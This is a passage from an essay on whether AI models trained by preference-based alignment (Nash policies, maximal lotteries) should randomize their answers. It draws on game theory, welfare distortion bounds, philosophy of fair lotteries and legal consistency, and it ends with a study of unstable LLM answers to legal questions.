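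Game theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy is an instruction to randomize. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, uses mixed strategies as one of three test cases for the claim that the usual interpretation of "strategy" does not match how theorists use the term. On the view Rubinstein endorses, an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. The probabilities in a Nash policy might likewise be part of the reasoning behind an answer rather than an instruction to choose one at random.

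In one of several more specific readings that Osborne and Rubinstein discuss, the probabilities are the other players' beliefs about what a player will do, and the player simply chooses an action. On this reading, a model could give the same response every time, as long as it is in the Nash mixture. The weakness, they note, is that the theory then predicts very little about which action a player will take.

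The probabilities can also be interpreted as shares of a population. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne (2004) explains that a population in which each member always takes the same action, with a fixed fraction taking each one, is equivalent, as a steady state, to one in which every member randomizes in those proportions. Similarly, a third of AI assistants could always answer red, a third blue and a third green. The public would receive the same mixture of answers as if every assistant randomized, but each assistant would be consistent.

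The economist John Harsanyi proposed a third reading in 1973, known as *purification*. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances. Now suppose each player also has a slight private preference for heads or tails, which varies from game to game and is equally likely to go either way. Each player can follow this preference without randomizing, and the opponent, who cannot see it, still finds heads and tails equally likely. Harsanyi showed that almost any mixed equilibrium can arise as the limit of such deterministic choices when the private preferences shrink to zero.

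Differences between users could also take the place of a random draw. An assistant that knows their tastes can give Ana red, Bob green and Carla blue. Each colour then appears a third of the time, and everyone gets their favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any lottery that is the same for everyone yields an average value of 1/2, while a policy that recognizes the types yields 1.

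The parallel with Harsanyi is imperfect, because his private differences belong to the player who acts, whereas here they belong to the users and the model has to learn them. Tailoring also produces the wrong proportions for a Nash policy. If all users get their favourite response, each response appears as often as users rank it first, as in random dictatorship. In the first of the two earlier populations, the most common response would then be G, which the Nash policy gives least often. Differences between users can replace the randomness in a proportional lottery, but they do not generally reproduce a maximal lottery.

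If the assistant knows nothing relevant about the user, it could let its answer depend on an irrelevant detail, such as the time of day. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a similar interpretation of randomization, in which players act on private information that they regard as irrelevant. They object that people normally give reasons for their choices, and that behaviour that depends on irrelevant factors is fragile. In their example, a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, so a change in the price of eggs alters how the firm acts. Both objections also apply to the assistant.

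### Protection against unknown preferences

The most technical argument for maximal lotteries concerns *welfare*, the average value that people get from the model's responses. If $W(y)$ is the average value of response $y$ across the population, the welfare of a policy is

$$W(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,W(y)$$

Comparisons show which response people prefer, but not how much it matters to them. The *distortion* of a policy measures how much welfare could be lost as a result. It is the largest ratio between the welfare of the best policy and the welfare of the chosen one, across all populations that could have produced the observed comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the chosen policy might deliver only half the welfare of the best one.

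The theorem in Halpern and colleagues' survey assumes that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means people more reliably pick the response they value more. The distortion of any maximal lottery is then at most $(\tfrac12+o(1))\beta$, whatever the data, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $\beta$ grows. When each annotator supplies only one comparison, no rule can guarantee lower distortion, apart from such vanishing terms.

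The result comes from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, who give the exact bound:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 0.2 more | Bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 |
| 20 | 98% | 10.00 |

The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably. People who barely prefer one response to another choose almost at random, so their inconsistency shows that the preference is weak. When they always pick their favourite, a slight preference and a strong one look the same. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for RLHF without a KL penalty, the guarantee is about twice as bad or worse when $\beta$ is large. With a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$, while the bound for NLHF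 stays the same.

The proof uses the fact that no rival beats the Nash policy. Let $L = 1/4$ be the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve $1/(1+e^{-t})$ at $t = 0$, and let $\ell$ be its average slope between $t = 0$ and $t = \beta$. Since the curve flattens, $\ell$ is smaller than $L$. For any two responses, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\,\bigl(L\,W(x)-\ell\,W(y)\bigr)$$

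If $x$ is drawn from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest welfare, the left side is zero or more on average, because the Nash policy loses to no rival. The right side must then be zero or more too, so the best policy's welfare is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and this ratio is the bound. The imaginary rival is useful even when no real one exists, because it stands in for the best policy, which the developer cannot identify.

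Maximizing welfare doesn't require randomizing, because welfare is linear in the probabilities. $W(\pi)$ is a weighted average of the values of single responses, so it cannot exceed the value of the best one. If the developer knew people's values, always giving the best response would do at least as well as any lottery. Icard's *Why Be Random?* describes the same consequence of standard Bayesian decision theory, which permits randomizing only between options that look equally attractive.

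A small example shows how ignorance changes this. Suppose that $\beta = 5$ and people's choices split evenly between A and B. In one possible population, about 20 percent value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80 percent value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority chooses A almost every time, but the majority chooses B only 62 percent of the time, so the comparisons come out even. Swapping A and B gives a second possible population with the same even split, so we can't tell from the comparisons which population we have.

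| Policy | Welfare, first population | Welfare, second population | Worst distortion of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Always B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Fair coin | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

A developer who considers the two populations equally likely expects a welfare of 0.14 from every policy. If the first seems slightly more likely, always giving A has the highest expected welfare. Uncertainty about the population is therefore not enough reason to mix answers, but it becomes one if the developer wants to limit the worst case, because a mixture doesn't depend entirely on one guess that could be wrong.

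The example also shows that this reasoning does not always support the Nash policy. In an exact tie, all three policies in the table are maximal lotteries, so the theorem gives them the same bound of 2.53 and does not favour the coin. If 51 percent choose A, the Nash policy always gives A, even though the data still fit a population in which B is worth 2.2 times as much as A. A fair coin between two responses has an expected value of at least half that of the better one, so its distortion cannot exceed 2, which makes it safer than the maximal lottery on these data.

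This is consistent with the theorem, which compares guarantees that hold for every population and any number of responses. The proof that no rule can do better uses a list of responses so long that a uniform lottery over it would give each good one very little probability. Still, the Nash policy does not mix in close two-way splits, where the worst-case argument for mixing is easiest to see.

Better data would weaken the argument further. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. The time people take to choose also gives information about how strong their preferences are. Knowing more about the users helps too. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 under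 NLHF to 1.08 by letting the lottery depend on group membership. But they also prove that the original bound cannot be improved when the available facts about users reveal nothing about their preferences.

The linearity objection also depends on measuring welfare as an average. Suppose two groups of equal size each value only one response, A for the first group and B for the second, and we multiply the groups' expected values instead of averaging them. Always giving A scores 1 × 0 = 0, while choosing between A and B with a fair coin scores ½ × ½ = ¼, so randomizing is better by this measure even with complete knowledge. Using this measure assumes that a chance of getting a good answer is a benefit in itself, which is a claim about fairness.

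### One answer for millions of people

The remaining argument is about scale, and it applies even when there are no cycles and preferences are known. An adviser who recommends the same book to everyone may reach a few dozen readers, but a widely used assistant that does so may reach millions, while equally good books go unread. Human advisers also tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas everyone who relies on one model can make the same mistake at once. Researchers call this dependence on one system, or on several very similar ones, *algorithmic monoculture*.

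Dhingra reviews evidence that models' outputs are unusually alike. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated samples from one model converge on the same ideas, and that independently trained models also give similar responses. They called this pattern the "Artificial Hivemind". Switching to another company's assistant may therefore add little variety. Moon and colleagues found that each additional model-written essay added less new content to a collection than the one before, and that this decline was faster than with human-written essays. Xu and colleagues found that stories with different wording still reused the same plot elements.

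The similarity also spreads to what people write with models. Dhingra cites a study by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used a language model as a creativity aid came up with ideas more like one another's. Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with an aligned model were less varied in meaning than essays they wrote with a base model, which has had no training on preferences. These findings are about what people write and don't establish that their opinions converge too, though that is plausible for readers who use the same assistant every day.

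Preference training probably adds to the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule, which RLHF approximates, is often criticised because it can favour bland responses that nobody much dislikes over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. They suggest sampling from a mixture of policies would preserve variety across a population, especially in creative work.

A maximal lottery is a poor way to vary answers, because it always gives the same answer when there is a Condorcet winner. If a slim majority of readers prefers one novel to each of the others, companies that trained Nash policies on similar populations would all recommend that novel to everyone.

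Variety also has a drawback when the answers differ in quality, because some users get a worse recommendation so that the public as a whole reads more widely. They might reasonably object, since they asked for the best answer the model could give. When several answers are about equally good, as with many requests for stories, names or holiday ideas, users lose little and the argument from scale is strongest. But almost any broad spread of answers would work in those cases, so the argument is no reason to prefer the precise probabilities of a maximal lottery.

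## Is a lottery fair to a user who sees only one draw?

If a chance of getting a good answer is a benefit in itself, a lottery can be better than any of the answers in it. Economists and philosophers have debated this idea for decades, mostly using cases where two people need something that only one can have.

### Diamond's coin

In 1955 John Harsanyi used a few axioms to derive utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the sum of people's welfare. One axiom requires society to choose between risky policies by their expected value. The economist Peter Diamond rejected that axiom in 1967. Segal illustrates the dispute in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* with a good that is worth 1 to whichever of two people gets it.

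| | Give it to person 1 | Give it to person 2 | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's expected welfare | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Person 2's expected welfare | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sums are equal, so on Harsanyi's axioms the coin is no better than giving the good to person 1. Diamond thought the coin was clearly better, because it gives person 2 a "fair shake".

Anyone who prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the good to person 1 must value something other than who ends up with it, because the toss never improves the result. If the coin lands heads, person 1 gets the good, as they would have without the toss, and if it lands tails, person 2 gets it, which is neither better nor worse to a planner who cares equally about both. A utilitarian can reply that losing without a chance is a worse outcome than losing a fair toss, and count the difference as part of people's welfare.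 *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) finds some truth in this reply, but notes that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction.

### Claims that cannot all be met

The philosopher John Broome tried to explain what the coin adds. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asks when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a good that not all of them can have. His 1990 paper "Fairness" answers in terms of *claims*. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to them, rather than merely having some other reason to provide it. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal treatment.

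When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither, a consequence that Piller draws out in *Treating Broome Fairly* and that many commentators have missed. That would waste the kidney, so the benefit of a transplant outweighs the unfairness. A lottery gives the patients equal chances but unequal outcomes, so it is less fair than giving the kidney to neither, but fairer than simply handing it to one of them.

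Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without tossing it.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply Broome's theory to algorithms that decide who gets a job interview, a medical treatment or a place on a training course. They require that people with stronger claims get better chances, and that everyone with a claim gets some chance. One lottery that meets both conditions gives each person a chance equal to their claim divided by the sum of all claims. If three people have claims of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to one place, their chances are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent. Always choosing the person with the highest score gives the other two no chance,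 even if one of them scored only slightly lower.

Jain and colleagues are especially concerned about people who lose repeatedly. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same pool of equally qualified applicants. If all three use the same ranking, 75 percent of the applicants get no interview. If each employer draws lots independently, 0.75³, or about 42 percent, get none, although the number of interviews is the same. A ranking also depends on uncertain predictions, so employers who share one can all misjudge the same person.

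The loss in expected utility from randomizing can be small. In one set of simulations, each decision-maker could select a quarter of the candidates. They gave half of their places to the candidates with the strongest claims and filled the rest by lottery from the next strongest. This reduced expected utility by about 2 percent, but when there were more than two decision-makers, the share of candidates rejected by all of them fell by over 20 percent.

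If users have claims to the answers they prefer, the same reasoning would count against an assistant that always sides with the majority. In a 51 to 49 split, the Nash policy gives the 49 percent no chance of getting their preferred answer, which violates the condition that everyone with a claim must have some chance. Random dictatorship meets this condition.

### Ana, Bob and Carla

The colour puzzle is a better case for the Nash policy, which gives red, blue and green with equal probability. The table shows how each person ranks the colour that the model gives.

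| Model's answer | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | first choice | second choice | last choice |
| Blue | second choice | last choice | first choice |
| Green | last choice | first choice | second choice |

If the developer fixes the answer as red, Ana always gets her first choice and Carla always gets her last. If the model draws a colour at random, each person has a one-third chance of getting their first, second or last choice. Economists call this *ex ante* fairness because it concerns people's chances before the draw, as opposed to *ex post* fairness, which concerns what they get.

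The outcome for each person depends on whether they all share a draw. If the developer draws one colour for everybody, one person always gets their first choice, one their second and one their last, and the draw only decides who gets which.

A chatbot normally makes a separate draw for each user, so there are 27 equally likely combinations. In one, all three people get their favourite, and in another, all three get their last choice. Nobody gets a last choice in 8 of the 27, whereas with a shared draw somebody always does. On average, though, one person in three gets a last choice either way.

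These equal chances come from the symmetry of the puzzle. In the earlier example with unequal majorities, the Nash policy gives R with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and G with probability 1/6. In the first of the two populations that fit those majorities, the 40 percent of people who rank G first get their favourite one time in six. The 25 percent who rank B first get theirs half the time, though nothing suggests that their claim is three times as strong.

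A draw with equal probabilities would give everyone, whatever their preferences, an equal chance of getting their first, second or third choice. But a third of the time, it would give an answer that almost nobody likes. Random dictatorship gives every person the same chance of having their preference decide the answer. Equal treatment therefore supports either of these lotteries more directly than it supports a maximal lottery.

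### What one answer can show

Suppose Carla asks for a colour from a model that is equally likely to answer red or blue, and it answers red. She can't tell from that one answer whether it was drawn by lottery or fixed by the developer.

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning gives a reason to doubt that the hidden chance did the user any good. Suppose you and another person both need rescuing, but the rescuer can save only one of you. The rescuer may toss a fair coin or save the person whose name is already written on a piece of paper. If you think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's, your prospects are the same either way, and you have no reason to pay for a coin toss. Counting the chance as a benefit in addition to the prospect of rescue would count it twice.

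Henning also considers how a loser would feel after the toss. Losers would be glad to hear that the authorities might cancel the result and hold a new lottery, even one with worse odds, and would not mourn the better chance they had just lost.

These arguments count most against the idea that having had a chance compensates the loser. Piller replies that Broome never relied on that idea. On Piller's reading, equal chances matter because they are one way of treating people equally, even if the loser is no better off for having had a chance. Carla could then accept that the lottery treated her fairly even though she got nothing from it.

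A developer could at least tell the user about the lottery. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, suggest publishing the whole distribution before making the draw. They study rankings of people that must include enough members of each group near the top, which moves some people below the place they would have earned on merit. In an example with eight people, the best single ranking moves one person down two places. A lottery over four rankings reduces the largest expected loss to three quarters of a place, and everyone can check the calculation. A developer could publish the probabilities for three colours just as easily. Free-form answers have too many possible wordings to list, so a developer would have to group them and publish a probability for each group.

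Even if Carla knows the published probabilities, she cannot tell whether the model followed them. A single red answer is consistent with any policy that can give red, including one that always does. Singh, Kempe and Joachims note in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) that it is difficult or impossible to verify that someone made a one-off decision at random, whereas statistical tests can check a long series. An auditor could run such tests on an assistant, but an ordinary user would have to trust the auditor.

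People seem to object to a lottery that only looked fair. Henning describes a coin that everyone reasonably believes to be fair until scientists find, after the toss, that it was heavily biased. Many people would say the loser has grounds for complaint, even though nobody intended to favour the winner. An assistant whose sampling settings distorted the published mixture would resemble that coin.

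García-Soriano and Bonchi's remedy is to make the draw by a transparent lottery or a coin-tossing protocol. With three colours, the company might pick 0, 1 or 2 and send Carla an encrypted record of its choice that it cannot later alter. Carla would then name a number of her own, and the company would reveal its number. They would add the two numbers, divide by 3 and use the remainder to select the colour. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot influence the result. This is a lot of effort for choosing a colour, but it would prove to Carla that the draw was fair, though not that one third was the right probability for each colour.

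The last difficulty would remain even if Carla could see and check everything. The Nash policy guarantees that no rival beats it on average. Against a rival that always gives green, the model loses by two to one when it draws red, wins by two to one when it draws blue and ties when it draws green. These results average to a tie, but each user receives only one colour, and every colour loses to one of the others by two to one.

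Some lotteries avoid this problem. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, draw only from rankings that each contain an acceptable number of people from every group, so the guarantee holds for every draw. This approach cannot work in a Condorcet cycle if the guarantee is that no majority prefers another response, because for every response in the cycle, a majority prefers some other one.

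A fixed answer has the same difficulty, so the difficulty does not show that the developer should always give red. But it matters when the majorities differ in size. In the cycle with unequal majorities, B loses by the smallest margin, so a developer who wants each answer to be as defensible as possible would always give B. The Nash policy gives R a third of the time, although 65 percent of people prefer G to R.

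### Do frequent users get their fair share?

Singh and colleagues explain why lotteries feel fairer when they are repeated. If two equally good candidates compete for one job and the employer tosses a coin, both have the same chance, but only one gets the job. If they compete many times, with a new toss each time, each wins about half the jobs, and the results become nearly as equal as the chances. Results might even out in the same way for someone who uses an assistant every day.

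Suppose Ana asks many questions, and on each one people's preferences form a symmetrical cycle like the one in the colour puzzle. Over 9 questions, she can expect to get her favourite answer 3 times, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Over 900 questions, she can expect to get it 300 times, with a standard deviation of 14. The share of her answers that are favourites therefore typically differs from one third by about 16 percentage points after 9 questions, but by only 1.6 after 900.

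But most of Ana's questions would not involve a lottery, because the Nash policy mixes answers only when the best responses form a cycle. If that happened on one prompt in a hundred, she would have to ask 90,000 questions to receive 900 draws, which would take more than twelve years at twenty questions a day.

The draws also differ in importance. If Ana gets her least preferred advice about whether to leave her job, several good film recommendations do not make up for it. Singh and colleagues observe that randomizing seems more natural when the stakes are low and the same choice comes up often, but people usually ask an assistant about their most serious decisions only a few times.

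Fixed answers can also even out. If the developer breaks each cycle by an arbitrary rule, Ana may win on colours, Bob on music and Carla on holidays. The lottery has a clear advantage only when fixed answers would make the same people lose again and again, the problem that worries Jain and colleagues. People with unusual tastes are most likely to lose repeatedly, but they usually lose to a stable majority. The Nash policy does not randomise in that case, so it favours them no more often than a fixed answer would.

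Singh and colleagues still prefer a coin flip to an arbitrary choice in a single case. An employer who picks an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 can easily defend the rule, but it is hardly less random than a coin flip. García-Soriano and Bonchi also defend lotteries for one-time decisions, such as university admissions, because the procedure can be fair even when the result is unequal. Both arguments are about allocating scarce places.

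### Answers do not have to be rationed

The most serious problem with using the philosophy of lotteries to justify random answers is that answers are not scarce. Diamond, Broome, and Jain and colleagues all write about goods that some people must go without. A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, but a model can tell Ana red without taking anything away from Carla. It can answer each user differently and, if it knows their tastes, give Ana, Bob and Carla their favourites, which separate lotteries do only one time in 27.

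Henning makes a similar distinction with a medical example. A doctor has 100 units of a drug to divide between two patients, and each unit raises a patient's chance of recovery by one percentage point. If each patient gets 50 units, there is a 25 percent chance that both recover. One patient's recovery does not prevent the other's, unlike in a rescue where the boat can reach only one person. Separate draws by an assistant involve even less conflict, since there is no limited supply to divide.

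Broome's theory therefore gives little support to a lottery here. Piller notes that claims should be satisfied where possible, and that a lottery is only second best to equal outcomes. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, goes further than Broome and argues that fairness in outcome always takes priority over the fairness of a lottery. If everyone can have their favourite colour, drawing lots makes the outcome worse with no gain in fairness.

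One reply is that the assistant often does not know what a user prefers. If it cannot tell Ana from Carla, it has to follow the same rule for both, and always giving red would favour Ana. A lottery gives them equal chances under that shared rule, even though the answers are not scarce. I think this is the best defence of random answers between separate users. But it no longer applies if Carla says she likes blue, and the assistant can also ask her or list all three colours and let her choose.

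Carla can also press the button that generates a new answer. Henning points out that a lottery gives someone a 50 percent chance of a good only if people treat the result as binding. Users of an assistant do not have to accept the first answer. If Carla makes three draws, she has a 70 percent chance of seeing blue at least once, and if she keeps going she will almost certainly see it. We can use the original one-third chance to estimate how long she may have to wait for blue, but it is little help in predicting which answer she will finally get.

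An assistant should not answer some questions by lottery, even when it knows nothing about the user. Piller imagines a lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice. On Broome's theory the marking is fair, because the lecturer treats all the students alike. Yet every student can complain, because each had a claim to a proper reading of the essay. Jain and colleagues argue that drawing lots would also be wrong in a criminal trial, because a defendant's claim to a correct verdict does not compete with anyone else's. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together has the same kind of claim to the best answer the assistant can give, however much other people disagree about it.

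### When one answer binds everyone

Lotteries make more sense where users must share one outcome, and the simplest case is a group that asks a question together. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a family outing for Sunday afternoon. The parents might offer to draw lots, but the children may reject this and prefer to stay at home rather than see a sibling win. If such a family asks an assistant to choose, the children's claims conflict because only one outing can take place. However, annotators' views about outings have no bearing on what is fair between the children, so only the children's own preferences are relevant. The family can also toss a coin where everyone can see it, which answers most of the doubts about hidden draws.

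An answer can also affect people who never asked for it. If an assistant recommends the same plumber to every user in a town, it could put the others out of business, even if they are just as good, because they all compete for the same customers. Singh and colleagues' work fits this case because it concerns fairness to whoever is being ranked rather than to the person who reads the ranking. They call a lottery over rankings *φ-fair* if each candidate's chance of a place in the top $k$ is at least $\varphi$ times the probability that the candidate belongs there on merit. When $\varphi = 1$, a plumber who has a 40 percent chance of being the best comes first 40 percent of the time.

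Singh and colleagues tested the idea at a 2020 computer science conference with a system that recommended papers. Half of the attendees who used it received rankings adjusted to be fairer to the papers. They conclude from this test and an experiment with film ratings that rankings can be highly fair with little loss of usefulness to users.

Repetition helps here, though it did not help Ana. Each user may need a plumber only once, but each plumber takes part in thousands of draws, so an auditor can check that each is chosen about as often as the published probabilities imply. But those probabilities should be based on evidence about who does good work, not on the margins that determine a maximal lottery.

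Rules about refusing requests raise a harder problem. Suppose people disagree about whether an assistant should explain how to pick common locks. The assistant could explain it to some users and refuse others, but householders would bear the risk no matter which users learned how. They couldn't protect themselves by choosing a stricter assistant.

A separate draw for each request would not work as a compromise, because users can ask again. If the assistant explained the method a third of the time, someone who asked ten times would have a 98 percent chance of getting it. Even at 1 percent, someone who asked a hundred times would have a 63 percent chance. To let chance settle the matter, the developer would have to draw once and apply the result to everyone.

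A lottery is plausible only if the competing claims are about equally strong. Piller discusses an example from the philosopher Brad Hooker, in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Hooker objects to giving the second person even one chance in a thousand. Piller agrees, and argues that Broome's theory allows this, because denying someone a tiny chance is a small unfairness compared with the risk that the person with the much weaker claim gets the medicine. Many refusal rules cover cases where one person's convenience conflicts with the safety of another person's life, and those claims are too unequal for a lottery.

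Lock-picking may be a closer call, since hobbyists and people locked out of their homes also have reasonable claims. If the developer set the rule by a single draw, both sides would have a chance of winning beforehand. The losing side would then live with the result for as long as the rule lasted, just as Carla would if the one shared draw came out red.

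## Should the same question always get the same answer?

A single draw that applies to everyone at least gives all users the same answer. A chatbot that makes a separate draw for each request lacks *ex post consistency*, the property that the same question in the same circumstances receives the same answer. An assistant that knows Ana likes red and Carla likes blue can suggest a different colour to each without being inconsistent, because their circumstances differ. Differences in wording don't make it inconsistent either, as long as the substance is the same.

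An assistant can be consistent between users, giving two people who ask the same question the same answer. It can be consistent over time, giving a user who asks again next week the same answer as before. And it can be consistent within a conversation, so that later replies fit earlier ones.

A model without memory treats a question from a second user the same way as a repeat from the first user a week later. It samples a new answer from $\pi(y \mid x)$ each time, so a mixed policy can give different answers. Within a conversation, the software includes the earlier exchange in the prompt, so the second response comes from a different distribution, which can put nearly all its probability on answers that fit the first. An assistant could choose between red and blue at random when Carla first asks, then stick to blue for the rest of the conversation.

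### How often would answers differ?

Two separate draws both give answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)^2$. The chance that they give different answers is therefore

$$1-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$$

| Probabilities of the answers | Two askings disagree | Three people all get the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 11% |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 61% | 17% |
| 51%, 49% | 50% | 25% |
| 90%, 10% | 18% | 73% |
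| 99%, 1% | 2% | 97% |

The second row shows the Nash policy for the earlier cycle with unequal majorities. Even when one answer has a probability of 90 percent, two colleagues who ask the same question will get different answers almost one time in five.

Users who dislike an answer can also generate another, as Carla could. If each draw gives a user's favourite with probability $p$, they need $1/p$ draws on average, which is three in an even three-way mixture. Whether they get their favourite then depends more on how many times they try than on luck.

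When the probabilities are unequal, people wait longer for the less likely answers. Under the Nash policy in the second row, people who want B need two draws on average and people who want G need six. G has the most first choices in the first of the two populations that fit this cycle, so the average wait there is 3.95 draws, compared with exactly three under random dictatorship. If everyone keeps drawing until they see their favourite, the answers they keep will match the population's first choices, and the developer's choice of probabilities will only affect how long each group waits.

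### Checkerboard laws

Inconsistency may also be wrong in principle. Suppose half the public wants abortion to be legal and half wants it banned, and the legislature compromises by banning it only for women born in even-numbered years. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses this example in *Law's Empire* (1986), where he tries to explain why most people would find such *checkerboard* statutes, as he calls them, unacceptable.

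Peters's *Foolish Consistency* (1996) sets out Dworkin's argument before criticizing it. Dworkin thinks fairness would favour the compromise, because it gives each side some influence over the result. Justice does not rule it out in advance either, since people who think a ban is unjust should prefer one that applies to half of all women to one that applies to all of them. If we could free only some of a tyrant's prisoners, we would not leave them all in prison because luck would decide who got out. Dworkin thinks people would still object if a computer programmed with opinion polls produced the compromise, so the problem is not that legislators have to vote for something they believe is wrong.

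Dworkin concludes that people must also care about an ideal he calls *integrity*, that a government should act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone. Under this ideal, lawmakers should try to make "the total set of laws morally coherent" (quoted in Marmor, 2004, *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*).

A model trained to answer moral questions in proportion to public opinion is much like Dworkin's computer. Its developer is also more like a legislature than a court. Peters compares a judge to a sailor repairing a ship at sea, one plank at a time, among planks that other people laid. A legislature can take the ship into dry dock and rebuild it. A developer who trains the model sets the probabilities for all users together, so any deliberate mixture of answers is the developer's own choice.

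The main difference is that laws are compulsory. A woman born in an even-numbered year can't escape the ban, but a user can ignore an assistant's advice or consult another assistant. Dworkin's objection therefore applies most directly where an assistant's answer determines what someone can have or do, such as when it refuses a request or tells applicants whether they qualify for a benefit. The objection is weaker for ordinary advice. But defenders of the lottery thesis can't rely too heavily on this difference, because Dworkin's ideal applies to decisions that a community makes together, and on their account the model's probabilities are such a decision.

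The objection also applies only to matters of principle. Peters notes that no principle is at stake when Congress chooses a shade of white for the Capitol building. The same is true when a chatbot names a colour, so Dworkin's argument gives no reason to object to a lottery in the colour puzzle.

Peters doubts that integrity is a separate ideal. He argues that the birth-year law is wrong because it treats every woman according to something irrelevant, and that the inconsistency is only a sign of that injustice. Westmoreland, another legal philosopher, also rejects the claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. This disagreement affects what an assistant should do after a mistake. Peters argues that no court should repeat an unjust decision for the sake of consistency. By the same reasoning, an assistant that stated the wrong dose of a medicine yesterday should state the right one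 today, and should correct itself even mid-conversation.

### Is an equal chance equal treatment?

A defender of lotteries can reply that a random draw treats people alike because it gives everyone the same odds. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) support a version of this idea in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, a paper on fairness in machine learning. They require that similar people have similar chances, and they criticize a lending rule that gives some applicants a fixed 50 percent chance of a loan. An applicant with a credit score of 25 has the same chance as one with a score of 49.5, though the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, though they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

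On this view, a model may randomize, but its probabilities should not jump when the question barely changes. A Nash policy's probabilities can jump even when preferences contain no cycle, because the policy switches answers when support crosses 50 percent. If rewording a question moves support for an answer from 51 to 49 percent, two users who word the same question differently can get opposite answers, even though each wording always gets the same answer.

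Peters considers an abortion lottery that gives every woman who applies a 50 percent chance of permission. He writes that whether it treats women alike depends on whether the treatment is the chance or the permission itself. In *Lucky in Your Judge*, Waldron (2008) judges equal treatment by the result. He argues that the law promises that like cases will end alike, and that giving litigants the same odds before the same unpredictable judges does not keep that promise. He adds that luck in court makes the law hard to plan around and lets outcomes depend on the wrong kind of reason.

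I think Waldron's view fits most questions of principle that people ask an assistant. Answers are not scarce, so the developer can usually give everyone the same result instead of the same chance.

Waldron's argument allows assistants to differ from one another, as long as each is consistent. When two countries have different laws, no single authority has treated like cases differently, and the same applies when two companies' assistants take opposite positions.

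The earlier argument for hedging against a wrong guess also applies to moral questions, and Peters accepts that some people might prefer to hedge this way. But if a developer thinks two positions are equally likely to be right, tossing a separate coin for each user would, on average, give bad advice to as many people as giving everyone the same answer, and it would make no individual user safer.

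Separate draws can also produce inconsistent answers to related questions. Waldron imagines two judges, each with a coherent scale of punishments. One would give a forger 15 years and an armed robber 30, while the other would give them 5 and 10. If the forger comes before the harsher judge and the robber before the milder one, the forger gets 15 years and the robber 10, though both judges consider robbery the more serious crime.

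An assistant that draws its answer at random for each question can give a single user inconsistent advice. Suppose two moral outlooks give opposite answers to five related questions, and the model follows each outlook half the time. If the user asks the questions in separate conversations, there is a 94 percent chance that the five answers mix the two outlooks, which leaves the user with a set of advice that neither side would give. Fixed answers can also conflict if the developer settles each question by a separate majority vote, but someone could find the conflict and correct it for every user.

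### Unstable answers in practice

Courts treat deliberate randomness as misconduct. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) describe a Virginia judge who decided a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court permanently removed him from office.

They then tested whether language models decide hard cases by chance too. They took 500 federal appeals that had split a panel of judges two to one, and had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each case, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. They put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, at a temperature of 0, which removes most but not all of the variation. They called a model unstable on a question if it favoured each party at least once.

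| Model | Questions with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

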